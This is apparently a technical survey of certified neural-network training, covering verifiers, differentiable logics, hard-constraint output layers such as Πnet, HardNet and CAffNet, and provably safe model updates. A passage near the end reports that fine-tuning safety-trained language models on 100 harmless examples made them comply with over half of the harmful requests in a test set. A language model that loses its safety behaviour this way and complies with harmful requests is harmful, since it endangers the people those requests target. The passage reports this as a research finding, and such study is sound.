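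Adversarially trained networks are accurate and hard to attack, but hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one that classified 88.23% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 2/255, on 73.26% of images. A branch-and-bound verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified the network as robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

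The most successful methods use a loss between the two extremes:

- SABR runs an attack, draws a small box around the input it finds, and propagates intervals from that box only. In the example with a = b = 1, any box a tenth as wide as the full range gives a lower bound of 0.9, so SABR would leave the compliant network alone.
- MTL-IBP trains on (1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(interval loss). With α = 0.1, the needless push in the example would be a tenth as strong.

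These losses can be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value is not a guarantee, and a verifier must provide the proof after training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, found that lowering α raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain value of α, certified accuracy fell sharply.

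Two recent methods also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist matches the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches its output probabilities. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the label. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

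| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, mixing in attacks made both ordinary and certified accuracy much better. At 8/255, it helped ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy has barely improved. Part of the progress reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. When Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods equally, MTL-IBP's lead over plain intervals in certified accuracy at 2/255 shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4.

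Better verifiers would not help much at a radius of 8/255. Attacks failed on 36.69% of the images for AD-CERT, less than a percentage point above its certified accuracy, so the network misclassifies almost all of the uncertified images, either as they are or under attack. SortNet does better at this radius with an architecture whose output can never change by more than its input. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations here.

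The ranking of the two imitation methods is less certain. When Melis and colleagues retrained both in the same setup, CC-Dist certified 59.80% at 2/255, below the 64.43% average that De Palma reported. They acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

All these certificates apply to particular test images. A developer has to run the verifier again for each new image and, if the true label is unknown, can prove only that the prediction is stable.

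*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) replaces the intervals with *zonotopes*. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5β, so the two relus give 1.5 + 0.5β and 0.5 + 0.5β. Both contain the same β, so subtracting them leaves exactly 1. If a relu's input can have either sign, the zonotope needs an extra vector to cover the relu's bend at zero, and the result is no longer exact.

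Set-based training computes a different gradient for each output in the zonotope, whereas other methods compute one gradient, usually for the worst output. Part of each gradient points towards the zonotope's centre, so each training step also shrinks the zonotope. The method aims to produce a network that a fast verifier can certify without branch and bound. Koller and colleagues report that it performs competitively with other robust training methods.

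### Turning a rule into a loss

Many requirements are not about small changes to an image. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that networks often fail to learn safety and correctness properties from data alone. A *differentiable logic* translates a written rule into a loss, which is added to the ordinary prediction loss during training.

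In a logic called DL2, the statement a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, work through the rule that 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10 for every permitted x. It becomes

max(0, 5 − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − 10)

An output of 4 has a loss of 1, an output of 12 has a loss of 2, and an output of 7 has no loss. A training step at the input that produces 4 raises the output, and a step at the input that produces 12 lowers it.

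*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) says a good translation must be sound, meaning that a low loss guarantees that the model satisfies the rule, and complete, meaning that a model that satisfies the rule has a low loss. According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), it is unclear which of the existing logics suits training best. Researchers can check properties of a translation by machine (see "Whether the code that ran is the algorithm that was proved").

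Even a perfect translation leaves the words "for every permitted x". Consider the network

f(x) = 7 + 50·relu(x − 0.4) − 100·relu(x − 0.5) + 50·relu(x − 0.6)

The output is 7 and the loss is zero at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but the output is 12 at x = 0.5. More samples would detect this spike, but a narrower one could always fit between them.

Gradient ascent can also fail to find a violation. At x = 0.45, the output is 9.5, which satisfies the rule, so the DL2 loss is flat and the search does not move. Flinkow and Monahan replace max(0, z) with the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ), whose slope is never zero. A search from x = 0.45 then reaches the violation at 0.5. A search from x = 0.2 still fails because the network's output is flat there.

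They tested their logic on a network that identifies the visible faces of a die, with the rule that it must never report two opposite faces together. A verifier proved that the rule held for all image changes of up to 16/255 on 91.2% of the test images, compared with 1.5% after training with DL2 and none after ordinary training. Prediction accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.9%. The work is still in progress, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 68 images.

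### When zero loss is a proof

A loss computed from output bounds covers every input, including those between samples. The method splits the range of x into cells, computes bounds [l, u] on the output in each cell, and sums max(0, 5 − l) + max(0, u − 10) over the cells. If the total is zero, the rule holds for every x in the range. On the cell [0.4, 0.6], interval arithmetic gives [−3, 17] for the network with the spike, so that cell adds 8 + 7 = 15 to the loss.

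Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply this idea to control systems with random disturbances. The goal is to prove that a system will probably reach a target before it enters an unsafe region. The proof takes the form of a *certificate*, a function V of the system's state that meets four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
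- V is at least β in the unsafe region.
- Outside the target and the unsafe region, V decreases on average as the system moves.

The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, because a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. A 95% guarantee therefore requires β = 20.

A neural network represents V. For each cell of the state space, the method bounds V and its average rate of change, and the loss sums the violations that these bounds allow. A loss of zero proves that all four conditions hold over the whole domain, without sampled data. The same loss can train the controller along with the certificate. To save computation, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

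The number of cells still grows quickly. The table gives averages over five runs for one family of systems, with the controller fixed.

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method that trained first and verified afterwards ran out of memory with three variables. Kong and colleagues also took about 23 hours to train a controller and certificate together for a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft.

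One method for larger systems samples states instead of dividing the space into cells. It fixes all but the last layer of a trained network and sets the last layer's weights so that the required conditions hold at every sample. This took 94 seconds with a million samples and ten state variables. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then fail on at most 0.013% of the space.

In ten dimensions, even that small a share could be a single cube with sides 41% as long as the domain's. The method gives no guarantee inside the violating region, and the bound on the probability of reaching the target holds only if the conditions hold there too. Kong and colleagues state this limitation.

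### Regions that a system never leaves

For some safety properties, checking only the boundary of a region is enough. A region is *invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays inside forever under all permitted disturbances. This holds if the motion never points outwards on any face of the boundary.

*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains controllers that make a chosen polytope, a region with flat faces, invariant, so that a system starting inside it never leaves. In one example, the controller sets the force on an object with position p and velocity v. The square with p and v both between −1 and 1 cannot be invariant, because at p = v = 1 the position is increasing and no force can stop the object instantly. Requiring p + v to stay between −1 and 1 as well cuts off that corner. The velocity is then at most 0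 on the face p = 1, so the object cannot leave through that face. With the force −2p − 3v, the whole region is invariant.

The method treats p, v and p + v as three coordinates, so the polytope becomes part of a box. It then computes interval bounds on the motion at each face of the box. If all the bounds have the right sign, the polytope is invariant. This check takes little enough computation to run at every training step. The loss penalises wrong signs, and training stops when all the signs are right.

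The method handles larger systems because the number of faces grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a partition. It certified a controller for a line of 28 vehicles, with 56 state variables, in about 25 minutes including setup. On a model of a self-balancing scooter, it took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for an earlier method based on sampling, but its certified region had only about a hundredth of the volume of the earlier method's. The developer also has to choose the polytope in advance. Nothing ensures that training will reach the right signs, and Harapanahalli and Coogan write only of a "hope" that it will.

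### Training, verifying and retraining

If a trained network fails verification, the verifier returns a counterexample, an input that violates the rule. The developer can add it to the training data, retrain and verify again. If a sound verifier eventually reports a proof, the guarantee holds however many rounds it took. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses the term *continuous verification* for using one specification in both training and verification.

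The loop can run forever even on a trivial problem. In the earlier model, the single parameter θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any input x between 0 and 1. If θ starts at 1 and the verifier always returns x = θ/2 as its counterexample, retraining lowers θ to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never reaches the compliant value 0. If the verifier instead returned the worst violation, x = 0, the loop would end after one round.

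A margin also solves the problem. If retraining keeps θ at least 0.01 below every counterexample found so far, θ falls to 0.49, 0.235 and so on, and becomes negative in the sixth round. The verifier then finds no violation.

The same argument works for networks under three conditions. Every retrained network must satisfy the rule at all the earlier counterexamples with a margin γ. Its output must change by at most L per unit of change in the input. The verifier must always return either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Each new counterexample is then more than γ/L away from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many such points. If γ = 0.5, L = 50 and the network has one input between 0 and 1, there can be at most 100 rounds. With ten such inputs, the limit is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

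The first condition is the hardest to guarantee, because it requires every retraining to succeed. Gradient descent may correct the network on one counterexample but make it fail on another, or no network of the chosen size may be correct on all of them. Verifiers do not always meet the third condition either. In the die experiment, the verifier timed out on five of the images at 16/255 without finding a proof or a counterexample. Kong and colleagues point out that some solvers return spurious counterexamples, which add further rounds of training.

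Training directly on bounds avoids the separate verifier but can also end without a certificate. Kong and colleagues prove that if some setting of the network's parameters satisfies all the conditions strictly, the loss at that setting approaches zero as the cells get smaller, but they do not prove that training finds such a setting. Their program stops when the loss is zero or when it reaches its computing limit. In the second case, a valid certificate may still exist.

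## Networks that cannot violate a constraint

Penalties, multipliers and certified training all rely on the network to learn the requirement, and training can end before it does. A *hard constraint* removes this risk with a fixed final layer, which moves the output of the ordinary layers into the permitted set if it lies outside. The requirement then holds for every input and all parameter values, and therefore throughout training.

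The layer provides all three guarantees for this one requirement: the finished model complies, any model trained on altered data would also comply, and a developer knows this before training starts. The outputs may still be poor in other respects, because the layer guarantees nothing else about them.

Suppose the one-parameter network f(x) = w·x must output at least 0.8 for every x from 1 to 2. For these inputs, a final layer replaces w·x with max(0.8, w·x). At w = 0, the network outputs 0.8 for both training inputs. A small change in w leaves both outputs at 0.8, so the gradient is zero and w stays at 0. If training starts at w = 0.45 instead, the raw output for the input 2 is 0.9, so the final output for that input depends on w. Training then moves w to 0.5, where the outputs are 0.8 and 1 and the average loss is 0.01, half the loss at w = 0.

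### Projecting the raw output

The usual way to correct a network's raw output is *projection*, which replaces it with the nearest permitted point. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a projection layer for permitted sets that are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The permitted set may depend on the input.

Suppose a network sets the outputs of two generators, which must add up to a demand of 1 and cannot be negative. If the network's raw output is (1.4, 0.2), the nearest permitted point is (1, 0). Subtracting 0.3 from both numbers gives (1.1, -0.1), which has the correct total but a negative second number. Raising that number to zero makes the total 1.1.

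Πnet therefore splits the requirements into two sets that are easy to project onto separately. The set A contains the points that satisfy the equalities, and the set K contains those that respect the limits on individual quantities. A limit on a combination, such as 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, becomes an equality that defines a new quantity and a limit on that quantity. The layer then repeats three updates, known as the Douglas–Rachford algorithm:

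1. Set z to the point of A nearest to s.
2. Set t to the point of K nearest to (2z − s + 2σ·y)/(1 + 2σ), where y is the raw output. For the newly defined quantities, use 2z − s instead.
3. Replace s with s + ω·(t − z).

The numbers σ and ω affect the speed of convergence. With σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and s starting at the raw output, the successive values of z in the generator example are (1.1, −0.1), (1.05, −0.05) and (1.025, −0.025), so the violation halves in every round. The total is exactly 1 each time, because z always lies in A. Πnet returns z after a fixed number of rounds, so its outputs satisfy the equalities but may violate the inequalities by a small amount.

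More rounds make this amount as small as desired if a permitted point exists and, for curved sets, a mild further condition holds. If the set has only flat faces, each extra digit of precision takes about the same number of additional rounds. The usual guarantee for general convex sets is weaker, and ten times the precision can take ten times as many rounds.

### The gradient through the layer

Training also requires computing how the corrected output changes with the raw one. For the raw output (0.8, 0.4), the layer returns (0.7, 0.3). Raising the first raw number by 0.1 raises the first corrected number by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05.

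Differentiating every round would require storing them all. Πnet instead uses the fact that, once the algorithm has converged, another round changes nothing. If Φ denotes one round, then s = Φ(s, y), and differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂s)·ds/dy = ∂Φ/∂y

An iterative solver finds an approximate solution, by default in at most 25 steps. If the matrix on the left has no inverse, the result is only a heuristic. This could slow training, but it could not cause a violation, because whether the constraint holds depends only on the forward computation.

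The gradient can also be exactly zero. Small changes to the raw output (1.4, 0.2) leave the corrected output at (1, 0), so only other examples can change the parameters during training.

### Why the layer must be present during training

Training an ordinary network and adding the projection afterwards can give an output that satisfies the constraint but is not the best one permitted. Grontas and colleagues give an example in which the output y must satisfy y ≤ x. Without the constraint, the best output is x + 2, so an ordinary network learns to give that. Projecting it then gives y = x, but the best permitted output is y = x − 2.

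With the layer present, the loss depends on the corrected output, so training favors x − 2. It may still fail to reach x − 2, because whenever the raw output is above x, the layer returns x and the gradient is zero. The raw output must therefore start below x on some inputs, and the updates from those inputs must also bring it below x on the others.

The difference also appeared in an experiment with 100 outputs, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. After about eight seconds of training, the outputs were on average 0.2% worse than a conventional solver's when Grontas and colleagues trained the network with the layer, and 2.2% worse when they added it only after training. Longer training reduced the first figure to 0.07% but did not improve the second. Some problems have no solution without their constraints, so an ordinary network's outputs would grow without limit if it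 were trained on them.

Their largest benchmark had a non-convex objective, 1,000 outputs, 500 equality constraints and 500 inequality constraints. The table gives the median time to solve 1,024 such problems after training.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| IPOPT, a conventional solver | About 3 hours |
| A general-purpose optimisation layer (JAXopt) | 19.4 seconds |
| Πnet | 0.28 seconds |
| DC3, which corrects outputs by gradient steps | 0.025 seconds |

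DC3 was fastest, but Grontas and colleagues consider its constraint violations on these problems too large for any meaningful application. The network with the general-purpose layer took about 14 hours to train. For a single small convex problem, a conventional solver took 0.0006 seconds and Πnet took 0.0055, so Πnet is most useful when problems are large or arrive in batches.

### Exact formulas for linear constraints

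POLICE, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2022, adjusts a network's layers so that the output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant) on a chosen convex region. A relu network is affine on any region where none of its units switches on or off, and if the region is convex, checking its corners is enough to establish this. An affine output also takes its highest and lowest values at corners, so the finished network is easy to verify when there are few of them. The earlier network relu(x + 1) − relu(x) is already affine for x between 0 and 1, so checking the two ends proves that its output is always 1 there, whereas interval bounds gave [0, 2]. Checking every corner becomes impractical with many inputs, since a box with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

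HardNet, by Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan, enforces linear inequalities A·y ≤ b, where A and b may depend on the input. It corrects the raw output y in a single step:

y − Aᵀ(A·Aᵀ)⁻¹·r

Here r lists how much y violates each constraint. The inverse exists only if the constraints are independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one constraint.

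*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. For each small enough subset of the constraints, its layer moves the raw output to a point where those constraints hold with equality. If many points qualify, a second trained network chooses among them. The layer then discards the candidates that violate any constraint and returns the remaining candidate nearest to the raw output. If the permitted set is not empty, at least one candidate remains, because the set has a corner, edge or other face that consists of all the points where some subset of the constraints holds with equality.

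The number of subsets limits how large a problem can be handled. With five outputs and 11 inequalities there are 1,023 subsets, but with 50 outputs and 100 inequalities there are about 7 × 10²⁹. A reduced version of CAffNet, which skips the subsets of intermediate size, cut the computing time by about 45% in one test without changing the results.

That test had five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. The table shows the results on 1,000 problems. A lower objective is better, and IPOPT reached −0.349.

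| Method | Equalities violated | Largest equality violation | Average objective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with a penalty | 100% | 0.027 | −0.176 | 0.001 seconds |
| HardNet | 99.98% | 0.014 | −0.318 | 0.002 seconds |
| CAffNet, feedforward | 0% | 0 | −0.343 | 1.3 seconds |
| CAffNet, transformer | 0% | 0 | −0.158 | 1.3 seconds |

IPOPT took 25.7 seconds. The comparison puts HardNet at a disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than outputs, which HardNet's guarantee does not cover.

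Zhao and colleagues also trained controllers to steer a wheeled robot around three obstacles. CAffNet violated no constraints, while HardNet and the penalty network each violated 2.6% and hit obstacles. CAffNet's average control objective, which measures mainly the distance from the goal (lower is better), was about twice as high as theirs, though their paths were not all permissible. When Zhao and colleagues added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. They note that CAffNet's commands can jump when two candidates are equally near.

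### Curved and divided sets

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the HardNet formula to non-linear constraints. At each round, their layer replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations at the current point and takes the step

y → y − Jᵀ(J·Jᵀ + εI)⁻¹·r

J contains the rates at which the constraints change with the outputs. The damping term εI keeps the step short and ensures that the inverse exists.

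Suppose a point (y₁, y₂) must stay outside a circle of radius 1, so that y₁² + y₂² ≥ 1. At (0.5, 0), J is (1, 0) and r is −0.75, so one step with ε = 0.3 moves the point to about (1.08, 0), which satisfies the constraint. But at the centre (0, 0), J is zero, so the point stays there however many rounds the layer runs.

The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the gradient of the squared violation is large wherever the violation is large, and this fails at the centre. The theorem also assumes that the squared violation is smooth, that the constraints change at a limited rate, and that ε is large enough. Under these assumptions, the squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round.

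In the main test, a HardNet++ network planned ten steps of a vehicle's motion around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 rounds of correction, the plans' objective values, where lower is better, were on average 1.4% higher than IPOPT's, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty method. HardNet++ violated the equations of motion by at most 0.058, while DC3 satisfied them exactly. HardNet++ did better on the obstacle constraint, with a largest violation of 0.006 compared with 0.066 for DC3. Because this violation is not zero, an engineer would need to leave a safety margin around the obstacle.

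Some permitted sets consist of several separate pieces. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles sets made of several polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. A classifier estimates the distance from the raw output to each piece, and the layer projects the output onto the piece with the smallest estimated distance.

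A badly trained classifier can choose a distant piece but cannot cause a violation. The layer gives each empty piece a score of 1, any piece that already contains the raw output a score of 0, and every other piece a score strictly between 0 and 1. It then chooses the piece with the lowest score, which is never empty if at least one piece is non-empty.

Chung and Kousik control a system by working backwards from a safe set of states to the actions that keep the system inside it. This requires a known piecewise linear model of the system's motion, and a safe set in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. Finding such a set is difficult, so they tested only simple systems in which the controller sets an object's acceleration. ShardNet kept these systems safe in every case on verified sets, with about a third of the loss of an earlier method that repairs controllers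 after training.

| Method | Requirements it can enforce | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| POLICE | An affine output on one convex region | Exact |
| HardNet | Independent linear constraints, no more than the outputs | Exact |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear constraints | Exact |
| Πnet | Convex sets | Exact for equalities, to a tolerance for inequalities |
| HardNet++ | Non-linear constraints | To a tolerance, under the theorem's conditions |
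| ShardNet | Unions of polyhedra | Exact, apart from the solver's numerical error |

### Whether training still converges

All of these theorems concern the final layer, and none of them proves that the parameters will settle at a good solution. For linear equalities, however, the fixed-kernel argument for very wide networks carries over. Let P be the part of the projection that removes forbidden changes. With two generators, P subtracts the average of two numbers from both, so that their total stays the same. If all the desired outputs satisfy the equalities, the errors e contain no forbidden part, and P·e = e. For squared loss, a training step then changes the errors to approximately

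e(t+1) ≈ e(t) − (η/n)·P·K·e(t)

On errors of this kind, the smallest eigenvalue of P·K is at least as large as that of K, the neural tangent kernel of the raw outputs. The constrained network therefore converges at least as fast as the theory guarantees for the unconstrained one. The argument holds only if the kernel stays nearly fixed, its smallest eigenvalue is positive and the learning rate is small enough.

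It does not extend to inequality constraints, because the projection can then remove the gradient entirely. The run from w = 0 at the start of this section satisfies its constraint at every step, but its loss stays at twice the minimum.

### Compliant but badly trained

That run also illustrates an objection to the whole approach: the layer can hide a poorly trained network. An output of 0 would reveal that the network had learned nothing, but with the layer the network outputs 0.8, which looks plausible.

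Zhao and colleagues prove that even with this layer, CAffNet can approximate any function that satisfies the constraints, as long as the underlying networks can approximate any function. They assume that the inputs are bounded, the constraints vary continuously with the input and the permitted set is never empty.

Projecting an output onto a convex set never moves it further from any target in that set. If the correct setting for the generators was (0.9, 0.1), for example, projection reduces the error from about 0.51 to about 0.14.

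Neither reply shows that training will find good parameters. The transformer version of CAffNet satisfied every constraint but had a worse average objective than the ordinary network with a penalty. A developer can detect such problems by recording how far the layer moves each raw output. Large corrections on many inputs suggest that the network has not learned to satisfy the constraints itself.

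### From power grids to text

A final layer can only enforce a condition that a program can compute from the input and the output. This approach suits power generators, whose total output must equal a known demand, and controllers with known limits on speed. Even in these cases, Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not ensure complete constraints or an accurate model of the system. For example, if a faulty sensor gives the wrong value for demand, the layer will make the generators' total output equal that wrong value.

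The closest equivalent for a language model is to constrain its output with a grammar. Before the model chooses each token, a program can set to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid text impossible, and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. Every finished text then follows the grammar, although a length limit can still cut a text off too early. A developer can use this to ensure that every finished output is a valid integer or a correctly formatted record.

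The same method can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", rescaling raises "yes" to 60% and "no" to 40%, and the reader sees a definite answer.

Checking a statement's grammar cannot guarantee that it is true. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same grammar, and a program can reject the second only by checking it against a source of facts. A developer could restrict answers to the entries in a database, but this would guarantee only that the answers match the database, including its errors. Likewise, a limit on a learned harm score would guarantee only that the score stays within the limit, even when the scoring model is wrong.

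## Keeping a guarantee through later updates

Developers keep training models after release to correct faults or adapt them to new data, and each training step on a new example also changes the model's outputs on old ones. A proof about one set of parameters no longer applies after the next training step, but a final layer that enforces a constraint keeps working however the parameters beneath it change.

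*Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities through further training, affects safety training too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started with language models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a test set, and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with more than 52% of the requests, even when the examples were the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with the safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several earlier papers that found the same weakness with standard instruction data. The effect varies. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, and in seven of the pairs the medical model broke safety rules less often. A developer therefore has to test again after every update.

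The usual remedies for forgetting are penalties. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the old task, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes to the model's old outputs. Neither comes with a proven limit on forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves limits for plain gradient descent, but only if the network's width, the number of examples and the length of training suit the number of tasks.

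### The safe update problem

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set a stricter goal. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly the model behaves on an example of the original task, and let M(θ, D) be the change that an update procedure makes to θ when given new data D. The procedure is δ-safe if, for every dataset D,

the average of φ(θ + M(θ, D), x, y) over the original task is at most δ

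Since D can be anything, the definition covers data written by an attacker. It also covers an empty D, so the current model must already meet the requirement. If it does, a procedure that never changes θ satisfies the definition.

To allow real updates, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region of parameter space that contains the current parameters and in which every point provably meets the requirement. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as a projection moves the parameters back into the region whenever they leave it.

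Suppose the one-parameter network f(x) = w·x must keep f(1) between 0.7 and 0.9, and w is now 0.8. Since f(1) = w, the domain is w in [0.7, 0.9]. The only new data point is b = (2, 1), which w = 0.5 fits exactly. One training step with η = 0.2 moves w to 0.56, the projection returns it to 0.7, and every later step also ends at 0.7. The loss on b falls from 0.18 to 0.08 instead of to zero. If an attacker changed the label of b to 1,000, w would stop at 0.9.

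The domain is a limit imposed on training, whereas a reachable parameter set describes where training can go. The proof doesn't have to follow the training steps, so its bounds don't widen as the run gets longer. If the domain is box-shaped, checking an updated model takes only one comparison per parameter. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a model could let other people fine-tune it within such limits. Someone who has the parameters can skip the projection, but the comparison would show if the model had left the domain.

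In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer had earlier attached a proof to every update, but their updates changed a model of the environment rather than a network's parameters.

### Finding a large region

With two parameters and f(x) = u·v·x, the same requirement allows every pair with u·v between 0.7 and 0.9, and these pairs form a curved strip. In larger networks the permitted region is too irregular to compute, so the method looks for a simpler shape inside it. The simplest is a box, which has one interval for each parameter. If u and v are both 0.894, a box that lets each vary between about 0.837 and 0.949 stays inside the strip, but it excludes other permitted pairs, such as u = 2 and v = 0.4. Zonotopes can tilt, so they could follow the strip more closely than a box.

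The search for a large box T uses a multiplier λ, as in constrained training:

1. Bound the worst average of φ over T, using interval bound propagation with intervals for the weights.
2. Raise λ if the bound exceeds δ, and otherwise lower it.
3. Move the ends of the intervals to increase size(T) − λ·(bound − δ), keeping the current parameters inside.
4. After many rounds, compute the bound once more for the final box and accept the box only if it passes.

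Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the average probability of the correct label instead. The final check uses accuracy itself.

The largest box is often not the most useful one, because the search can enlarge a box by widening the intervals of parameters that hardly affect the output, while the parameters that the next task needs stay almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning, so they save several boxes and choose among them during the update.

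A few examples of the next task help more. In a test with two tasks of handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. Fixing the 5% of parameters most important to the first task raised it to 39%. Using data from the second task to choose which parameters could move, and fixing the other 82.5%, raised it to 73%. The results varied widely between runs.

### InterContiNet and the image experiments

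*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, that also trains networks inside boxes. For each task, the method first trains the centre of the box. It then starts with the widest intervals that fit inside the previous task's box and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. Each box lies inside the previous one, so all earlier guarantees still hold.

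They split each dataset into five tasks and trained the network on them one after another. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over all five tasks after the last one was learned. "Task known" means the network is told which task an image belongs to. "Shared labels" means all tasks use the same two labels, and "all classes" means the network must choose among all ten classes.

| Test | Plain training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet |
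|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), task known | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| Digits, shared labels | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 |
| Digits, all classes | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, shared labels | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 |

InterContiNet mostly matched or beat EWC, which also restricts parameters, so the guarantee did little harm to performance by that standard. LwF, which restricts outputs, did better than InterContiNet in four of the six tests, once by 20 points.

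The certified accuracy can be far below the actual accuracy. On images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. A threshold of 95% guaranteed that it would keep at least 95% of that accuracy, or about 90.5%, for the rest of training. A threshold of 5% guaranteed almost nothing, yet first-task accuracy still stayed above 90%.

In the experiments of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's boxes tended to shrink until the parameters could hardly change. Their method searches for a large box instead of accepting the first one that passes. On the digits, they trained a small convolutional network and could apply the box to all its parameters. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, its accuracy was competitive with EWC and LwF, neither of which gives a certificate. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 15 to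 20 for the methods without certificates.

On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, a larger image network, on the first task and then updated only a small classifier on top of it. When the tasks shared labels, their method was consistently more accurate than the baselines, but the minimum accuracy it certified was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved. Choosing among all the classes remained very hard for every method.

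### Certified updates to language-model classifiers

The experiments with foundation models, large models trained on broad data, changed much less of each model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used models from companies such as OpenAI and Voyage to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. They kept these models frozen and trained only a single linear layer to classify the texts from their embeddings.

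For hate speech, they first trained this layer on the Jigsaw dataset and computed a box that guaranteed a minimum balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on that dataset. They then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. The certified minimum on Jigsaw was often substantial. Accuracy on the new dataset sometimes fell slightly, and in some cases matched or exceeded that of a baseline built on M2-BERT, one of the embedding models. A second experiment adapted a classifier of positive, neutral and negative reviews from English to other languages. The certificates were informative here too, and accuracy was comparable to EWC's with several embedding models.

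These results show that certified updates can be useful in a system that contains a language model, but they don't show that updates to the language model itself can be certified. A linear layer is the easiest case because its interval bounds are exact for each example. The specifications also covered classification accuracy, not refusals, which training on 100 harmless examples can undo. Methods without certificates already work at the scale of language models. For example, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested constraints on weights and activations in four chat models with about seven to nine billion parameters.

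### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning. Its specification lists the actions that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. In any state where such an action exists, the agent's most probable action must be safe.

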